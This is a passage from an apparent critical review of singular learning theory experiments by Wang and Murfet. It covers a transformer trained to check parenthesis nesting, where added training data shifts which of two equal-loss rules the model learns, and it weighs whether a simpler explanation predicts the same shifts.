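The method predicted the direction of these effects, but one could have guessed it without the method, because removing the loss on repeated sequences removes most of the training signal for induction. Wang and Murfet also calculated the weights from a model that had already formed the heads. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can identify relevant data, but it does not show that they can predict a structure before anyone has observed it.

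### Selecting between two rules with equal loss

Their other experiment is a sharper test of the LLC. A transformer is trained to classify whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as ")(", so it can classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting each type of parenthesis. Testing it on the missing sequences shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

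Both rules can reach essentially zero training loss, so under the theory the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected the LLC of each rule. They then generated more examples of the kinds whose estimated effects differed most between the two rules, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Added examples | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing sequences |
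|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.0% |
| Correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.4% |
| Nearly equal counts, with closing parentheses often ahead | Rises for counting | Falls for both, mostly for nesting | 49.7% |

With the first kind of added example, all 100 models learned to count. With the second kind, more models learned nesting, as intended, but the LLC changed unexpectedly. Wang and Murfet suggest that their formula, which applies to very small changes in the data, may be inaccurate for changes this large. The relative difference in LLC still moved in favour of nesting.

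Of these interventions, this one comes closest to testing predictions made in advance from singular learning theory. The researchers used the theory to choose the data, and both changes in behaviour went in the predicted direction, although one of the predicted changes in λ was wrong. The experiment also avoids a weakness of the autoencoder experiments, where a fall in loss could explain each transition.

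The examples suggest a simpler explanation, though. If a sequence is correctly nested until its last two parentheses, a nesting check can detect very little before the end, but the total count is wrong. Training on many such sequences should encourage counting. When the counts are nearly equal but closing parentheses often come too early, checking the order is easier than counting exactly, which should encourage nesting. Someone could predict both shifts this way without estimating λ. Experimenters could test whether the LLC adds anything by comparing data chosen by susceptibilities with data chosen by this reasoning, especially in a task where the two methods disagree.
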